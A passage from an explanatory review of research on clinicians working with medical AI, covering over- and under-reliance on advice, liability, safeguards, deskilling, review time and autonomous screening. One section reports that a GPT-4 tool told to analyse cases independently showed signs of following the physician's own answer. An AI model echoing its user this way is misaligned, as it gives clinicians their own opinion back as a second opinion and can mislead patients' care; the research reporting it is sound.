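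Hospitals can't ethically plant errors in the care of real patients, so evidence from practice is less direct. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed a large US health system as it introduced software that looks for blood clots in the lungs. Their data cover 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists. Radiologists rejected about 30 per cent of the software's positive flags in the first year and about 12 per cent in the second.

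Radiologists may have learned that the software was usually right, or they may have stopped checking. The researchers also mention the possibility that hospitals encouraged agreement to limit missed diagnoses and liability, as the experiments on jurors would lead one to expect. They can't tell which explanation is right because they mostly compared the software with the radiologists' own reports, not with an independent diagnosis. Radiologists diagnosed a clot on 10.1 per cent of scans before the software was introduced and 10.3 per cent after, which is some evidence that they didn't accept its false alarms wholesale.

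In the same data, radiologists rejected 18.5 per cent of positive flags on day shifts and 15.4 per cent at night, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither experience nor the number of scans they read made a clear difference to how often they rejected flags. Individuals varied much more, with some radiologists rejecting half of the flags and others accepting nearly all of them.

The most reassuring evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI-supported breast screening in about 106,000 women, which Sánchez also reviews. Radiologists using AI found more cancers at screening, and 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women came to light between screening rounds, compared with 1.76 without AI. The rate with AI should have been higher if radiologists had been overlooking many tumours because the software left them unmarked. Some women may still have had a tumour missed because of the software, but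 in this programme they did not outnumber the women it helped.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which a language-model chatbot prepared real patients for a specialist's consultation. The physicians' notes were almost indistinguishable from those written without the chatbot, which suggests that the physicians did not just copy its assessments. The comparison does not show what they did when the chatbot was wrong.

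### A thousand cases, and whom to blame

Even a model that improves care overall can harm people who would have been fine without it. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, clinicians alone are right 80 per cent of the time, and the model is wrong in 100 cases. With the model, the clinicians' accuracy rises to 88 per cent where the advice is right and falls to 30 per cent where it is wrong.

| Correct diagnoses | Advice right (900 cases) | Advice wrong (100 cases) | All 1,000 |
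|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Clinicians with the model | 792 | 30 | 822 |
| Change | 72 gained | 50 lost | 22 gained |

Average accuracy rises from 80 to 82.2 per cent. A hospital that tracked only this average would miss the 50 patients who now have a wrong diagnosis they would not have had before, and who are not among the 72 who benefited. If the model were wrong in more than about 138 cases, the clinicians would be more accurate without it.

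The 72 whom the model helped have no reason to sue and will probably never know that it helped them, but the 50 may well sue, and each of their records will show that a clinician accepted bad advice. Sánchez cites a September 2026 opinion article by Sokol, which reports that NHS Resolution, the body that handles negligence claims against the health service in England, has received its first claims that identify AI as a possible factor.

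A clinician facing such a claim could argue that most colleagues would have made the same mistake, since 70 of the 100 cases with wrong advice ended in error. This is a serious argument where courts measure care by what competent colleagues do, but it isn't conclusive, because experiments show how clinicians behave, not what their profession accepts as competent. The defence is strongest for a subtle error that careful specialists also miss.

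The figures also affect claims against the developer. Of the 70 patients with a wrong diagnosis after wrong advice, 50 (71 per cent) would have had the right one if the clinician had worked alone, so any of the 70 could argue that the advice more likely than not caused the mistake. But if the model's errors fell on hard cases, and clinicians alone would have solved only 50 of those 100, the advice would account for just 20 of the 70 errors (29 per cent) and the same argument would fail. An expert witness would therefore need to know how often clinicians without AI are right on the cases that the model gets wrong. Trials that compare wrong advice only with correct advice, such as the Pakistani and mammography experiments, do not measure this.

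Researchers have now seen radiologists, dermatologists, hospital physicians and nurses defer to wrong AI advice, including some who had special training and some who were shown the model's reasons. This makes it harder for a developer to argue that it could not have foreseen such deference. A developer that relies on clinicians to catch the software's errors can measure how often they miss them, and so can a hospital before it starts using the software.

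An individual clinician has much less evidence. If 50 clinicians shared the 1,000 cases equally, each would see 20, receive wrong advice about twice and be misled about once. The advice would be right in the other 18 cases, and it might look no different on the screen from the wrong advice.

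## How often do clinicians disregard good advice?

Most of a good model's advice is right, so a clinician who discounts all of it to guard against errors can do more harm than good. In one 2026 trial, physicians who had the correct diagnosis on screen kept a wrong one about half the time. In another, Kenyan clinicians fully followed only a fifth of a model's most serious warnings, although reviewers thought nine in ten were sound.

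### A calculation of under-reliance

Suppose 100 of a clinic's 1,000 patients have a disease. A model flags 90 per cent of the patients who have it and clears 90 per cent of those who do not. It therefore flags 90 sick patients and 90 healthy ones. A clinician who gave a patient a 10 per cent chance of disease before seeing the flag should raise that to 50 per cent.

The same sum works with odds. A chance of 10 per cent is odds of 1 to 9. Because a flag is nine times as likely in a sick patient as in a healthy one, it multiplies the odds by 9 and makes them even. On a logarithmic scale, multiplying becomes adding, and a weight shows how much of the evidence the clinician uses:

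log(new odds) = log(old odds) + weight × log(9)

A clinician who gives the flag its proper weight of 1 arrives at a probability of 50 per cent. A clinician who gives it half that weight multiplies the odds by the square root of 9, which is 3, so the odds become 3 to 9, or 25 per cent.

If this clinician orders a scan only when they put the chance of disease above one in three, none of the 180 flagged patients gets one, though 90 of them have the disease. The clinician took the advice into account, but these patients are no better off than if the clinician had ignored it.

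Clinicians can be right to give a model's advice less than full weight. The model may be less accurate at their clinic than its developer reported, or its advice may repeat something they have already noticed.

### How radiologists weighed a model against themselves

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) measured these weights among 227 radiologists. The radiologists read chest X-rays of past Stanford patients, estimated the probability of each finding and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. They saw the X-ray alone, or with a model's predicted probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The model, CheXpert, used only the image.

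Some of the radiologists read the same patients with and without the model, so the researchers could see how each opinion changed. One group had at least two weeks between sessions to give them time to forget the cases. Most of these findings have no definitive test, so the researchers compared every answer with the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

The model was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their estimates about 18 per cent closer to the model's but did not make them more accurate on average. Clinical history, which the model never saw, reduced the radiologists' error by 4 per cent. Someone who perfectly combined the model's predictions with the radiologists' own judgements would have outperformed 86 per cent of the radiologists.

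On the scale used above, the radiologists gave the model's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own opinion 0.88. A clinician with those weights would put the flagged patient's chance of disease at about 20 per cent instead of 50. The researchers call this automation neglect. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found automation neglect in a separate experiment on how people update their beliefs after AI recommendations.

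The radiologists became less accurate with the model when its prediction was uncertain, and when they had been confident that nothing was wrong. Automation neglect alone would have made them slightly more accurate, because someone who underweights good evidence still moves in the right direction. The explanation that best fitted the data was that they also mistakenly treated the model's prediction as independent of their own opinion, although both came from the same X-ray.

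For example, a radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 25 per cent. The model flags the scan only because of the same shadow, so the flag adds no information and the estimate should stay at 25 per cent. But a radiologist who treats the flag as new evidence and applies the weights from the experiment will raise the estimate to about 40 per cent. The radiologists' decisions implied they considered a missed finding about twice as bad as a false alarm, which makes follow-up worthwhile above a one-in-three chance of disease. The redundant flag would therefore lead to an unnecessary follow-up.

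The researchers then calculated who should read each X-ray, assuming that a radiologist's reading costs $10. If a missed finding cost less than $100, the model should decide almost every case alone. If it cost far more, radiologists should be involved in about half of the cases, mostly without seeing the model's prediction. When the model was confident, it did better alone than a radiologist did with its help, and when it was uncertain, its prediction tended to mislead radiologists. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports that Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, has proposed a similar system, in which AI would read the cases it is confident about, and clinicians would read the rest and see its advice only when they were unsure.

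This seriously challenges augmented intelligence, because in the best arrangement the researchers found, the clinician and the model rarely work on the same case. But the calculation covers one finding at a time, while a radiologist has to look for everything on the X-ray. The model dates from 2019, and the researchers warn that the result may not apply to generative AI. Results also varied widely around the average, and 48 per cent of the radiologists did improve with the model's help.

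### Language models that outscore their users

A language model can generate reasons as well as a probability, which might make its advice easier to weigh. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested this in late 2023 with 50 US physicians and six written cases. Half the physicians could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references. Graders awarded points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and sensible next steps. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

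That well-known result does not show that physicians disregarded good advice. The researchers had carefully refined the prompt they gave GPT-4, while the physicians had to write their own, and 14 of the 50 had used the chatbot at most once before. Physicians who wrote poor prompts may never have received good advice. Sánchez points out that the trial did not test this or any other explanation.

The same group also tested decisions about what to do for a patient. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial with 92 physicians, those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it. They also took longer and did not reliably outperform GPT-4 alone, according to *AI Consilium* (2026).

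Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) reused the 2023 cases and scoring with a different tool in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. Their customised GPT-4 analysed each case, compared its conclusions with the physician's and criticised both. Physicians scored 85 per cent when they saw its analysis first and 82 per cent when they answered before seeing it, compared with 75 per cent using conventional resources. The model alone scored between 87 and 90 per cent, depending on the measure. The gap between the model alone and the physicians using it was not statistically significant, but with only 70 physicians the trial could easily have missed a small difference.

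The gap remained with a newer model, GPT-5. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave difficult kidney cases to 97 participants, mostly French nephrologists. Those in the AI group answered first, then saw GPT-5's suggestions and could revise their answers. An answer counted as right if its top three diagnoses included the correct one.

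| Trial | Clinicians without AI | Clinicians with AI | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, customised GPT-4 | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87–90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues, GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

With AI, the kidney specialists closed about half of the gap between their unaided colleagues and GPT-5. Poor prompting cannot explain the other half, because the researchers had prepared the suggestions in advance. In 178 answers, the physician was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. The physician switched to the right diagnosis in 85 (48 per cent) and stayed wrong in the other 93. This is much clearer evidence of under-reliance than the 2023 trial provided.

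Only one of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after bad advice. But the 69 appear to be all the initially correct answers, including those where GPT-5 agreed, so the figure does not show how often wrong advice misled a physician. The AI group's first answers were also correct less often than the other group's, at 25.4 per cent compared with 37.2 per cent. Physicians who knew that help was coming may have tried less hard at first.

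Other studies fit this pattern. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians rarely abandoned a correct diagnosis when the model was wrong, but sometimes failed to adopt its correct suggestions. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled the available trials and found that clinicians using AI did not always outperform AI alone.

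All of these cases were tidy written summaries, so a high score does not show that a model could examine a patient or identify which parts of a messy history matter.

### Red alerts in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult into its records system, using the language model GPT-4o, and tested it with real patients. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and an internship but are not physicians. AI Consult checks the officer's notes during the visit, but the officer makes every decision. The tool shows green for no concerns, yellow for advice the officer can choose to open, or red for a serious problem the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

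Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits to officers with or without the tool. Physicians who rated a sample of the notes found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among officers who had it. (OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.)

At first, however, the officers often left red alerts unresolved. In the first month, they resolved only slightly more of the problems than colleagues whose alerts the system recorded but did not display. Some of the causes had little to do with trust. The tool was slow, and some officers wrote their notes after the patient had left for the pharmacy. Penda made the tool faster, coached the officers and showed each one how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their colleagues'. The rate then fell substantially.

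The randomised trial that followed, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 officers and gave the officers no extra incentive to use the advice. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients whose officer had AI Consult and 2.0 per cent of the others. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, but this difference could be due to chance. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. Officers with the tool recorded appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans more often.

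A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts. They rated the advice in 918 as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and in 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers fully followed 195 alerts, partly followed 573 and did not follow 232. The panel considered 716 of the officers' 1,000 responses unjustified. At most 195 of those 716 were cases of full compliance, so in at least 521 the officer had not fully followed the advice.

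That is strong evidence of under-reliance in ordinary care, though how much harm it did is unclear. An officer who partly followed an alert may have done the most important part, and few patients in either group got worse. Penda's method of comparing officers by their unresolved alerts would probably help, but an officer can improve that score by following all the advice, including the 4 per cent that is unsafe or inappropriate.

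### Why clinicians override alerts

Clinicians were dismissing computer warnings long before language models. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of drug safety alerts from rule-based systems that check prescriptions.

*Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Karen Nanji and colleagues, 2014) examined 157,483 alerts, of which clinicians overrode 52.6 per cent. Reviewers judged about 53 per cent of a sample of those overrides appropriate, which suggests that clinicians overrode about 28 of every 100 alerts for good reason and 25 without one.

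Reviewers agreed with 92 per cent of decisions to override allergy warnings but only 12 per cent of decisions to override warnings about kidney function. A physician can safely dismiss an allergy warning if the patient has taken the drug before without trouble, or if the recorded "allergy" was only an upset stomach. A kidney warning is more likely to rest on a laboratory result that the physician has not taken into account.

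People also stop reading alerts when too many are irrelevant. In testing, AI Consult raised red alerts for minor gaps in a patient's history, so Penda's developers made the threshold more lenient.

Clinicians with similar override rates can also have different habits. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied software that finds blood clots in the lungs and recorded how often radiologists moved the pointer over an alert to look at it. Those who did so for about 8 per cent of alerts agreed with 81 per cent of the software's positive findings, as did those who did so for about 45 per cent. The first group may have been bypassing the software and the second checking it closely.

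### When does the pair beat the better partner?

Most of these trials show that clinicians do better with a model than without one, but it is harder for the pair to beat the better of the two working alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments in medicine and other fields and found that, on average, the pair did worse than the better partner. According to MIT Sloan, the pair tended to gain when the human was better than the AI and when the task involved creating content.

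The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, before most trials of language models in medicine. But Liu and colleagues' later review of 52 health care studies, summarised in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, also found that human-AI teams outperformed both the human alone and the AI alone less often than expected.

Under-reliance can produce this result even if the clinician never accepts a wrong answer. Suppose a model is right in 90 of 100 cases and a clinician in 80. The clinician is right in 6 of the 10 cases the model gets wrong, and wrong in 16 of the 90 it gets right. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would be right 96 times. If the clinician keeps every correct answer but accepts only half of the 16 good corrections, about the rate in the kidney trial, the pair is right 88 times, better than the clinician alone but worse than the model. To beat the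 model, the clinician would have to accept at least 11 of the 16.

If the clinician were more accurate than the AI, accepting just a few good corrections would be enough to make the pair more accurate than either alone. That helps explain why human-AI combinations did better in experiments where the human outperformed the AI.

The clinician does not have to be the one who combines human and AI answers. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which pooling the two gave better results than using either alone, because people and models made different mistakes. Clinicians and models therefore have complementary knowledge, but clinicians often fail to use it when they have the final say.

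A hospital that must have a clinician make the decision mainly needs to know whether its clinicians do better with the model than without it. The comparison with the model alone matters more when someone proposes to let the model decide without them.

### Underweighting advice and still being misled

These findings of under-reliance are compatible with the trials with planted errors, in which clinicians often accepted wrong advice. A clinician who cannot tell when the model is wrong will do badly at both rejecting bad advice and accepting good advice.

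Suppose a clinician disagrees with a model 100 times, and the model is right in 90 of those cases. If the clinician accepts the model's advice half the time, roughly at random, they reject 45 pieces of good advice and accept 5 pieces of bad advice. A trial that tested only bad advice would find that the clinician accepts half of the model's errors, while a trial that tested only good advice would find that they reject half of its corrections.

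The X-ray experiment shows how this can happen without randomness. Using the same two weights, a radiologist arrives at 20 per cent when the correct answer is 50 per cent, and at 40 per cent when it is 25 per cent. In the first case the radiologist dismisses a warning that should have led to follow-up, and in the second orders follow-up because of a flag that added no information.

Telling clinicians to trust the model more, or less, mostly trades one kind of error for the other. If the clinician with 100 disagreements accepted the model's advice 80 per cent of the time, they would reject 18 pieces of good advice and accept 8 pieces of bad advice. Total errors would fall from 50 to 26, but three more patients would be harmed by advice the clinician had been right to doubt. If the model were right in only 30 of the 100 disagreements, the same change would raise total errors from 50 to 62.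 Fear of liability for following non-standard advice pushes clinicians towards rejection whether the model is right in 90 of the 100 disagreements or in 30.

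## What makes a clinician's review of model advice more reliable?

A useful safeguard has to help clinicians tell right advice from wrong, not just change how much they trust the model. Some trials of safeguards measured only overall accuracy, which may not show which of these effects the safeguard had.

### Explanations

A clinician who can read a model's reasons may notice one that does not fit the patient. The heatmaps that Jabbour and colleagues tested barely helped, but a language model can give its reasons in words, which should be easier to check than a heatmap.

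Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, report the most encouraging result. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 published cases each, with scans, and randomly assigned them to work without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4:

| Advice | Model's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
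|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis alone | 75% | 5.0 points (could be chance) | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with short reasons | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points (could be chance) | 63–80% |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The researchers think the step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists judge when to override the model. The last column gives that explanation little support, because radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a diagnosis alone. Some of the gain probably came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in one more case out of 20 when it reasoned step by step. When all three kinds of advice were equally right or wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect. But that comparison left out cases where the AI made a larger difference, and a separate analysis that adjusted for the quality of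 the advice still favoured the reasoning.

In this experiment, radiologists who saw a ranked list of five options were the most likely to follow a wrong first choice. This is evidence against the view in the FDA's 2022 guidance that a single answer poses a greater risk of automation bias than a list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so people stop thinking about what might be missing.

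Other experiments found that explanations make advice more persuasive whether or not it is right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants followed 69.9 per cent of the correct advice without explanations and 74.6 per cent with them. They rejected 40.0 per cent of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, though this drop in rejections could be due to chance.

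Source citations had a similar effect on the dermatology physicians whom Chanda and colleagues studied. When a physician was wrong and the model was right, the physician switched in 77 per cent of cases if a cited passage seemed to support the model, and in 34 per cent if none did. But apparent support also led physicians to give up correct answers when the model was wrong. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) likewise concludes from earlier clinical research that almost every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to advice, without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad.

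### Confidence and error rates

A busy clinician can use warnings that the model may be wrong to decide which cases to check carefully. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, two kinds of warning cue raised scores by 7.6 points, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. Physicians saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on benchmark tests, and each recommendation came with an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light, based on the average of three language models from different families. It isn't clear from the trial which cue helped.

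The traffic light would probably be less convincing in ordinary use, because half of the trial's cases contained planted errors. Suppose the light turns red for 80 per cent of wrong recommendations and 10 per cent of right ones. If half of all recommendations are wrong, 89 per cent of red lights mark a real error. If only 5 per cent are wrong, about 30 per cent do, and clinicians may start to ignore them as they ignore other alerts. Three other models may also be worse at spotting errors they would have made themselves than errors a researcher planted.

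Showing clinicians an AI's performance figures does not always increase their trust in it. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* reviews an experiment on sore throats in which clinicians rated their trust at 4.65 when they saw the AI's performance figures, compared with 4.95 for a familiar scoring rule. The AI's advice was always correct, so the experiment did not test whether the figures helped clinicians catch mistakes.

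### Judging first and reading twice

A clinician who writes down a diagnosis before seeing the model's can compare the two. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites earlier evidence that designs that force people to think can reduce over-reliance on a tool but make it less pleasant to use.

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who answered before seeing the AI's analysis scored slightly lower than those who saw it first. An earlier version of the paper, *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), reports an overall gap of 3 points, which could be due to chance, and a gap of 8.9 points on the final diagnosis and next steps, which is unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-4 was very accurate on these cases, so physicians mostly scored better by taking its advice. Answering first might work better where the advice is often wrong, but the trial did not test this.

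Answering first also had an unexpected drawback. The researchers had told the model to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answer, but its analysis showed signs of following that answer. A physician who wants a second opinion may therefore get their own opinion back. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) describe the general problem in the title of a later paper, *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*. The simplest remedy is software that can store the clinician's answer without showing it to the model until the model has finished.

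Clinicians who read twice look at the evidence again after the AI's result appears. Mock jurors blamed radiologists less for missing a bleed when the radiologists had read twice, but that does not show that reading twice leads to fewer missed bleeds. An essay in Time recommends reading twice, based on a Duke University test of software that looks for swelling and tiny bleeds on brain scans. The software helped expert radiologists find these signs but also raised false alarms, so the Duke team advised radiologists to read each scan carefully before consulting the software.

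A second look is useful only if the radiologist re-examines the image. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents read mammograms again with AI and gave reasons for any changes. Some changed a rating because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When residents became more confident without changing the rating, the main reason was trust in the AI rather than anything new they had found on the image.

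### Training

Training can teach clinicians how to question a model and what kinds of mistake it makes. *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), a talk announcement from the Saudi university KAUST, describes a randomised trial in which a structured course in AI literacy raised diagnostic accuracy by 27.5 percentage points. That is the largest gain from any safeguard discussed here, but the figure is for overall accuracy. Much of the gain could come from physicians learning to get good answers from the model rather than to reject bad ones.

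In the Pakistan trial, planted errors still misled trained physicians, and there was no untrained group for comparison. Henry reported that the AMA's delegates decided in June 2026 that training is "highly recommended" before physicians use AI in the medical record. The recommendation is sensible, but a training certificate is weak evidence that a clinician can catch the model's errors.

### Sending each case to the right reader

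If clinicians weigh a model's advice badly, a hospital could ask them to weigh it in only some cases. Agarwal and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment suggested letting the model decide alone when it was confident.

*OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) develops the idea with data from the same experiment. For each X-ray, its method chooses between the AI alone, a radiologist alone, and a radiologist with AI, taking into account the cost of involving a radiologist. The data include 159 radiologists who each read 15 X-rays with the AI and 15 without it, under otherwise similar conditions. Both studies calculated their results from past X-rays, and neither used routing to decide a patient's care.

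The MASAI breast-screening trial in Sweden tested a milder form of routing with real patients. The software's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, which cut the number of readings by about 44 per cent. At least one radiologist still read every image. Under full routing, no clinician would review the cases where the model is confident, so nobody would catch its errors in those cases.

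### Does the ability to review last?

All of these safeguards rely on clinicians who could find the answer without the model. The best-known evidence that this ability may fade is a Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). Four centres introduced software that marks possible growths, then switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI before the software was introduced with 648 done without it afterwards. Doctors detected adenomas, or precancerous growths, in 28.4 per cent of the earlier procedures and 22.4 per cent of the later ones. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

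The study was observational, so something else could have caused the fall. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), a Stanford gastroenterologist warned that the patients probably differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. She also noted that the study did not report how long doctors spent examining the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. The centres also became much busier because Poland had suspended its screening programme, which freed them to take other patients. Total procedures rose from 795 to 1,382.

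Another figure in the study suggests that more than skill had changed. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of procedures in the later period, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Either the loss of skill was large enough to outweigh the software's help, or the later patients had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors looked less carefully. In a published reply to letters about the study, the researchers called their work "hypothesis-generating".

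Later evidence is more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used similar software. They counted the share of procedures in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
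|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly worse after the software was gone. But for the experienced doctors, the result is compatible with anything between a fall to about 23 per cent and a rise to about 31 per cent. They found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose much skill. The inexperienced doctors had nearly two years of practice between their first procedures and the final phase, and what they learned in that time could have hidden some loss of skill.

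Both studies may be right. When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors may regain the lost skill once they stop using the software. That would do little to help a hospital that uses the software permanently, because its clinicians have to catch errors while they are still used to having help.

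*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to work out what had gone wrong and what to do next, which are the skills a clinician needs to review model advice. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), cancer-treatment staff said they had become slower at planning radiotherapy without AI. One doctor now plans at least one case a week without it to stay in practice. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed formally scheduling such practice sessions, with the AI turned off. Nobody has yet shown how many sessions would be enough.

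### What review costs in time

Clinicians may take longer when they judge a case before seeing the AI's advice. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians took an average of 688 seconds per case when they answered first and 631 when they saw the AI first. The 57-second difference could be due to chance, but it rose to 92 seconds and became statistically significant when the researchers excluded physicians who had not followed the instructions. For a doctor who uses the model with 20 patients a day, these differences would add roughly 19 to 31 minutes a day.

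Judging the case first probably takes more time than the tool saves. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that in the 2023 trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians took 519 seconds per case with GPT-4 and 565 without it. That 46-second saving could be due to chance. If it is real, and judging first adds 57 seconds, the clinic is 11 seconds slower per case than without the model. These were written cases, and either figure could be larger or smaller with a real patient waiting for an answer.

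Reading each scan twice, first unaided and then with the software's result, cannot save reading time, because the radiologist does a full reading before seeing that result. Suppose the unaided reading takes five minutes, checking the software's result takes 15 seconds, and the radiologist spends another two minutes on the one scan in ten where the two disagree. The average is then 5 minutes 27 seconds, so a hospital that bought the software to cut each reading to four minutes gets none of the saving it wanted. The extra 27 seconds may still be worthwhile for a hospital that bought the software as a second opinion to find more disease.

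A hospital can also leave its staff less time for review by giving them more work. In the health system that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied, the number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled after the clot-detection software arrived, while the time taken to make a diagnosis stayed stable. Patient mortality did not change, so there is no sign that patients suffered. But a manager who plans staffing around the software's speed should first work out how much of that speed depends on radiologists not checking the software's results.

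A compromise is to require a full independent judgment in a random tenth of cases. Each judgment takes 57 to 92 seconds, so this would add six to nine seconds to the average case. It would not protect patients in the other nine-tenths, but it would keep clinicians practised at making their own judgments and let the hospital measure how often they and the model disagree.

### How a hospital could tell that review is real

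The most informative measure is the override rate, split by whether the advice was right. The overall rate doesn't show whether clinicians can tell wrong advice from right. Suppose a model makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and two departments each override 76 of them. The first department rejects 40 of the wrong recommendations and 36 of the right ones. The second rejects 4 wrong and 72 right, which is about what it would achieve by choosing at random.

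Researchers have already used the split measure in experiments. Physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues adopted 64.3 per cent of the model's correct answers when their own had been wrong, and kept their own correct answers at almost the same rate when the model was wrong. Hospitals would find the measure harder to use because they need both the clinician's first opinion and a reliable final diagnosis. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues tried to check diagnoses made in ordinary care against follow-up scans. When radiologists had diagnosed a clot that the software did not detect, radiologist and software agreed that 54 per cent of the later scans showed no clot. Some of the original diagnoses may have been wrong, but treatment could also have dissolved a real clot.

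Seeded test cases avoid this problem because the hospital knows the answers in advance. It could take old scans with confirmed diagnoses, attach wrong advice to some, and ask clinicians to review them in a separate test system so that no false result reaches a patient's record. Researchers have used this method repeatedly to study automation bias, but it is not yet an established hospital check. Clinicians who know they are being tested may look harder than usual, so they will probably do no better in routine work than they did on the test.

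Measuring how reliably clinicians catch errors also requires enough seeded cases. A clinician who catches 14 of 20 planted errors scores 70 per cent, but their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 88 per cent. If ten clinicians together catch 140 of 200, the range for the group narrows to about 64 to 76 per cent. Seeded cases are therefore better for judging a department or a product's design than for disciplining one person.

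Time spent before acceptance is the easiest measure to collect, since the software can record it automatically. Researchers have logged the time per case in trials, and Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues tracked whether radiologists moved the pointer over an alert. A very short time can prove that no review took place, as with Cigna's insurance claims, but a long time is much weaker evidence of a review because the clinician may have been doing something else. A hospital should use the times to decide where to send seeded cases, not as a target, because if it set a minimum of 30 seconds, some staff would wait 30 seconds and then click "accept".

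## Who answers when the AI acts without a clinician?

Clinicians need time to review a model's advice properly, and their review often fails, so some developers leave the clinician out. The developer of an autonomous system cannot defend a lawsuit by saying that a clinician made the decision. The maker of an autonomous eye test has accepted this and bought malpractice insurance. In Utah, the state and a chatbot company have a more complicated arrangement for renewing prescriptions.

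### An eye test that gives its own result

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and early treatment usually prevents blindness. Doctors recommend that people with diabetes have regular eye examinations, but many do not. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first device to screen for the disease without a clinician interpreting the images. Its maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, later renamed it LumineticsCore.

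A staff member at an ordinary clinic photographs each retina twice and uploads the pictures to the software. Nobody at the clinic needs to know how to read them. If the pictures are clear enough, the software either reports more than mild retinopathy and refers the patient to an eye specialist, or advises another test in 12 months.

Michael Abràmoff, the ophthalmologist who founded the company, and colleagues tested the system on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Specialists at an independent centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes. Among the 819 people with complete results, the software detected 173 of the 198 who had more than mild retinopathy (87 per cent) and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not (90 per cent). At those rates, if a clinic tested 1,000 patients and 100 had the disease, the software would miss about 13 of them and refer about 94 people without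 it.

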